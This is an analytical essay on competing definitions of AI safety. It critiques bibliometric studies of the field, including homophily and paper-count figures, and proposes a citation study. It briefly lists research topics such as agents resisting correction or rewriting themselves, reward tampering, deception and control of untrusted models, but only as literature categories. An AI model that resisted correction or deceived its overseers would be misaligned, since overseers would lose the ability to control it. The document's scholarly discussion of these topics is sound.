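Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception against two narrower definitions. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause. The Engineering Conception limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering. Khlaaf and Dobbe make the weaker claim that AI developers should learn from those methods. Many researchers would probably accept the Safety Conception if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think researchers in the field often act as though one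 of the narrower definitions were true.

Their argument asks which meaning of "AI safety" would be most useful, not which meaning people already have in mind. It runs as follows.

1. A good definition should explain what the field's standard examples have in common, and using it should help to reduce harm from AI.
2. Preventing harm is what unites work as different as anomaly detection and philosophical arguments about why an agent might seek power.
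3. Narrower definitions leave out standard examples. Most research on robustness concerns existing systems and has no special connection with extinction, so the Catastrophic Conception would exclude it. The Engineering Conception would exclude the philosophy.
4. A wider definition would admit projects that have nothing to do with harm, and they would have nothing in common with the rest.
5. A field prevents the most harm if it chooses projects and experts by how much harm they are likely to prevent. A narrower definition rules some of them out before anyone has made the comparison.
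6. The Safety Conception is therefore the best definition.

The third step is the most convincing. Language models write both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both. A definition of safety that covers only the bomb-making instructions separates two problems with the same cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also point out that if two teams ran the same experiment on a current model, and only one added a sentence about future systems, only that team would count as doing safety research under the Catastrophic Conception.

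However, their own definition has a similar problem, because it depends on a project's aim. Training an image model like CLIP would count as safety research if the team's goal was to prevent accidents, but not if it was to get a better product.

A common worry is that so wide a concept excludes nothing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that many moral questions about AI fall outside it, such as whether a government has the right to let a machine make a decision, what a company owes to people its system has already harmed, and how AI might improve political representation. AI safety, as they define it, is therefore narrower than AI ethics. But their definition doesn't separate safety from ordinary engineering, since anyone who fixes a bug in a self-driving car to prevent crashes is aiming to reduce harm from AI. The National Science Foundation's 2023 call for proposals needed a separate exclusion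 to draw that line.

The fifth step also proves less than it seems to. Choosing projects on their merits may prevent the most harm, but people can do that across several fields as well as within one. Cardiologists study only hearts, and a health service can still divide its money sensibly between cardiology and cancer research. The argument works only if research outside "AI safety" loses money or influence because of the label. That may well happen, but a philosophical argument can't establish how donors and governments behave.

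### Only extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a superintelligent machine built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, has made the opposite complaint. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that most people in AI safety work on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He has also used the deliberately clumsy name "AI notkilleveryoneism" for work on that danger, because people tend to start using broader names for other subjects.

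His essay suggests two reasons for a narrow definition. If a field includes both easy and hard problems, researchers who need publications will move to the easy ones, and the field will appear to make progress while its most important problem goes unsolved. The second reason is that nobody can learn from extinction, so people would have to succeed on their first attempt to control a system capable of killing everyone.

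Harding and Kirk-Giannini would reply that work on catastrophes can still come first under a wide definition if it deserves to, though they suspect it does not. But this assumes that people can judge merit fairly across such different problems, and they write that technical work is much easier to assess on systems that exist. Reviewers who prefer results they can check would favour work on current systems even if preventing extinction mattered more, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint.

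The narrow definition works only if people agree about which research would help to prevent extinction. Someone who accepted the grades in Hendrycks's 2021 agenda, which linked all 12 of its problems to permanent catastrophes, could adopt it and exclude almost nothing. Yudkowsky would exclude most of the list, because he doubts that such work will carry over to a superintelligence.

In 2020, Critch and Krueger avoided part of the dispute by calling the prevention of extinction "existential safety", which left the term "AI safety" for everyone else to use. This would not satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who object to a separate discipline for existential risk under any name.

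### A community with its own culture

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety as sociologists in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in First Monday in 2024. They described it as a community whose members share moral convictions and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come largely from effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examined the community's web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research and prize competitions, and argued that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a student might discover the subject on a forum, read a forecast that makes it seem urgent, and then enter a competition that rewards work on it.

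This account defines the field by its members and their habits, so two people can study the same problem and only one of them count as part of the field. A researcher who posts about anomaly detection on the Alignment Forum would be part of AI safety, but a control engineer who has never heard of the forum would not, even with a government grant for "safe" learning systems. The account therefore fits catastrophe-focused alignment much better than it fits accident research. It doesn't show whether the community's ideas are independent of the engineer's, because a closed group can still borrow most of its methods from outside.

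### A plural field

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed the published literature and rejected the association of AI safety with existential risk. They argued that the association does damage because it may exclude people who work on safety for other reasons, lead the public to think the field is only about extinction, and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

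The review searched two large databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain a term such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with the design, training, use or removal of a system. This produced 2,666 papers. Following references from 11 influential works, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", added another 117. Screening by title, abstract and then full text left 383, about one in seven. The review excluded papers that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI and papers that applied only to one narrow use.

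They sorted the 383 papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, and its most cited papers include those that introduced Hendrycks and Gimpel's method for detecting unfamiliar inputs and ImageNet-C, a set of damaged photographs. The next largest groups cover a lack of monitoring, misspecified systems and a lack of control over what agents do, followed by unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing distributions. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contains papers on agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction, and the few papers that directly discuss existential risk.

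Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology, and that the field should have room for many motives. They did not dismiss existential risk, but their review shows that AI safety is not only about extinction, since a large body of research on safe machine learning has other themes.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search is much weaker evidence about how large each part of the field is. Searching for "robust" favors research on robustness. Some of the results come from older statistics, such as classifiers that tolerate wrong labels, whose developers probably did not think of themselves as working in AI safety. The databases also leave out the forums and most of the preprints where people worried about catastrophe often publish, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. If they had searched the Alignment Forum instead, the smallest group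 would probably have been one of the largest.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration among AI safety and ethics researchers. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and selected those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442. Roytburg and Miller drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked any two who had written one together.

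Their main result is a homophily of 83.1%. Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, and here it means the share of links that join two authors from the same group. Suppose a network has 882 links between safety authors, 682 between ethics authors and 318 between the groups. Its homophily is

(882 + 682) / (882 + 682 + 318) = 83.1%

The share is 882/(882 + 318) = 73.5% for safety authors alone and 682/(682 + 318) = 68.2% for ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller report the same three percentages. The overall figure is higher than either group's because a link between the groups is counted in both groups' calculations but only once in the total.

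A homophily of 83.1% looks less extreme when compared with the roughly 51% expected by chance. In this example, about 55% of link ends belong to safety authors, so if people chose their co-authors at random, about 0.55² + 0.45² of the links would join members of the same group.

The figure also depends on how Roytburg and Miller treated authors who use both vocabularies. By their count, 51% of the authors in the network were mixed in this way. They classed an author as "pure" safety only if none of the author's papers matched an ethics keyword, and as pure ethics only if none matched a safety keyword, so the two kinds of author could never have written a paper together. Yet the percentages imply links between the groups, and they fit together exactly when there are only two groups. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each mixed author to the side that author leaned towards. Their statement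 that four in five collaborations join people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics is therefore too strong.

The method is also partly circular, because authors' labels come from the same papers that link them. Two people who wrote the same two papers and nothing else must have the same label and be linked. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this breaks the connection between an author's label and papers, so almost any labels based on shared papers would pass the test. It would be better to label each pair of co-authors using only papers they did not write together.

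Other measurements in the study suggest a smaller gap. Among pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were connected within five steps through the network, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers were further from one another than from safety researchers.

### A map of problems

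In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (March 2026, later revised), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they added work from 35 organisations and some individual researchers to the papers from their earlier review, for a total of 1,780 safety papers. The organisations range from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Princeton's Safe Robotics Lab.

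A comparison of safety and ethics papers found that both fields study opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak regulation and distribution shift, though often for different reasons. When a model's data change, a safety researcher might ask how much accuracy it loses, while an ethics researcher might ask whether the loss falls mainly on one group of people. Unsafe exploration and outside tampering with an agent's reward signal appeared almost only in the safety papers, and recourse against automated decisions almost only in the ethics papers.

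They also had a language model score how much each paper engages with the other field and combines ideas from both. The scores showed little of either in 95.4% of papers. Only 59 papers did both substantially, and another 32 mainly argued against the other field. The two researchers' own scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the final check was not fully independent.

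None of those 91 papers dealt with robustness and resistance to attacks, compared with about 20% of the papers that stayed out of the debate. Safety and ethics overlapped mainly on the question of whose values a system should learn. So robustness researchers take very little part in the debate. They may belong to neither camp, or a paper about altered pixels may offer few occasions to discuss it. The study's data can't distinguish between these explanations, because robustness researchers and people worried about extinction are both counted as safety and never compared.

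### From 34 papers to 1,282

*Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, uses a narrower definition. It sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences with the help of language models. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but the share of safety papers still rose from 0.5% to 6.4% and overtook that of ethics papers.

Silva defines safety as making highly capable systems aligned, understandable or secure, with misuse, loss of control and catastrophe as the main dangers. Silva chose this definition because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action, not because it is a good one. Silva's main argument is that the definition excludes racial harm. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

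Silva recognised that the definition partly guarantees this result, since it assigns most work on bias to ethics. Silva therefore also examined 254 papers about race in both classes and recorded the words used for the harm in each abstract. Only three abstracts described it in the language of safety. This finding is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on how Silva classified the papers.

Some of the growth in safety papers probably reflects a change in the systems being studied rather than a new interest in catastrophe. Under Silva's rules, attacks on image classifiers count as "reliability", a separate class, while attacks on language models count as safety. A team that attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would appear to have moved into safety without changing its problem or methods. Many researchers did switch to language models in those years.

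Even this narrow class contains little research on the dangers that define it. Interpretability, attempts to make models misbehave, and alignment training account for 72% of the papers. Control of untrusted models, deception, dangerous abilities, and biological risk account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva left out preprints and company reports, where much of the research on these dangers appears.

### The same papers under different labels

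| Study | Papers | Where robustness, distribution shift and anomaly detection go |
|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 383 | Safety. "Robust" is a search term, and noise and outliers form the largest group |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 | Safety. "AI robustness", "distributional shift" and "out-of-distribution" are safety keywords |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | 3,555 | Safety. The collection builds on the 2025 review |
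| Silva | 69,290 | Reliability for narrow models, along with estimates of uncertainty; safety for language models and agents |

Silva tests how much the labels matter by reclassifying 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. Silva's rules put 27.3% of them in safety, 31.0% in reliability, 32.1% in general machine learning and 9.6% in ethics. The new definition therefore removed nearly three quarters of the papers from the field. Those moved to general machine learning include work on cautious reinforcement learning, which has been part of accident research from the beginning. The two studies agreed much more about ethics, where 81.1% of the papers kept their label.

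A study that classifies robustness research as safety research cannot show that the two are separate. For example, robustness researchers might have 1,000 links with each other, and researchers worried about extinction might have another 1,000, with no links between the two groups. A study that labels both groups "safety" would count 2,000 links within the field and report perfect cohesion, just as it would if the two groups wrote every paper together. The homophily that Roytburg and Miller measured is compatible with either situation.

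Defining safety by catastrophe and classing other robustness research separately can also prejudge whether the two are distinct, because the definition itself separates them. Silva's figures for safety and reliability would support a claim of separation only if the study also showed that the people, methods or references differ.

Researchers' histories of the field have the same effect. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and present "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as the paper that turned their concerns into a technical programme. This account makes distribution shift look like an offshoot of worry about superintelligence, though the paper's discussion of it draws on statistics and econometrics.

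### A study that could find a divide

None of these studies measures citations between accident research and catastrophe-focused alignment. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded references to another field only between safety and ethics, and found that 40% of safety papers mentioned ethics and 25% of ethics papers mentioned safety. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citation because people cite work for many reasons, and a citation doesn't show that two groups cooperate. But citations would be more useful for studying the relation between accident research and alignment, since one group can learn from another without working with it.

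A suitable study would start with papers on particular problems, whether or not they use the word "safety". It would need to cover control engineering and statistics journals, machine learning conferences, preprints, and Alignment Forum posts. The period should start before 2016 so that the effect of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is visible.

Readers would then label each paper by the failure it studies and, separately, by the harm it cites as motivation. A paper on anomaly detection that mentions extinction would get a different pair of labels from one that mentions only cars. The readers should include people from both kinds of research and should not see author names or reference lists. Stated motives are unreliable, as Hendrycks's admission about his 2021 agenda shows, so the researchers should repeat the analysis using only the failure labels.

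The simplest measure compares actual citations with the number that chance would produce. For citations from group A to group B, it is

citations from A to B / (all citations by A × B's share of the papers available to cite)

The calculation should count only citations within the collection and give more weight to older or widely cited papers, since any author is more likely to cite them. Suppose, as an invented example, that accident papers make up 80% of the weighted total and catastrophe papers 20%. If accident researchers make 10,000 citations, 2,000 would be expected to go to catastrophe papers. If only 300 do, the ratio is 300/2,000 = 0.15. If catastrophe researchers make 4,000 citations, 3,200 would be expected to go to accident papers. If 1,600 do, the ratio is 1,600/3,200 = 0.5. Catastrophe researchers in this example use accident research much more than accident researchers use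 theirs.

A low ratio would not be enough to show a divide, because specialists of every kind mostly cite one another. The study would also have to measure the ratio between two areas of accident research, such as safe reinforcement learning and attacks on image classifiers. If that ratio were also 0.15, the separation between accident and catastrophe research would not be unusual.

The researchers should also read a sample of the citations. A paper may cite another for a method, as an example, or only to acknowledge well-known work in the introduction. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would attract many citations of the last kind, so it would be sensible to calculate the ratios with and without it. The researchers should also exclude self-citations, because a few people who do both kinds of research, such as Hendrycks and Steinhardt, could otherwise make the two literatures look closer than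 they are.

Finally, researchers should repeat the whole calculation under several definitions, including one like Silva's and one like Roytburg and Miller's. If a gap appeared under all of them, the choice of definition could not explain it. A small version could use the code and annotated list of papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have published. Someone could divide their 1,780 safety papers into accident and catastrophe research and ask the same questions about engagement for those two groups.
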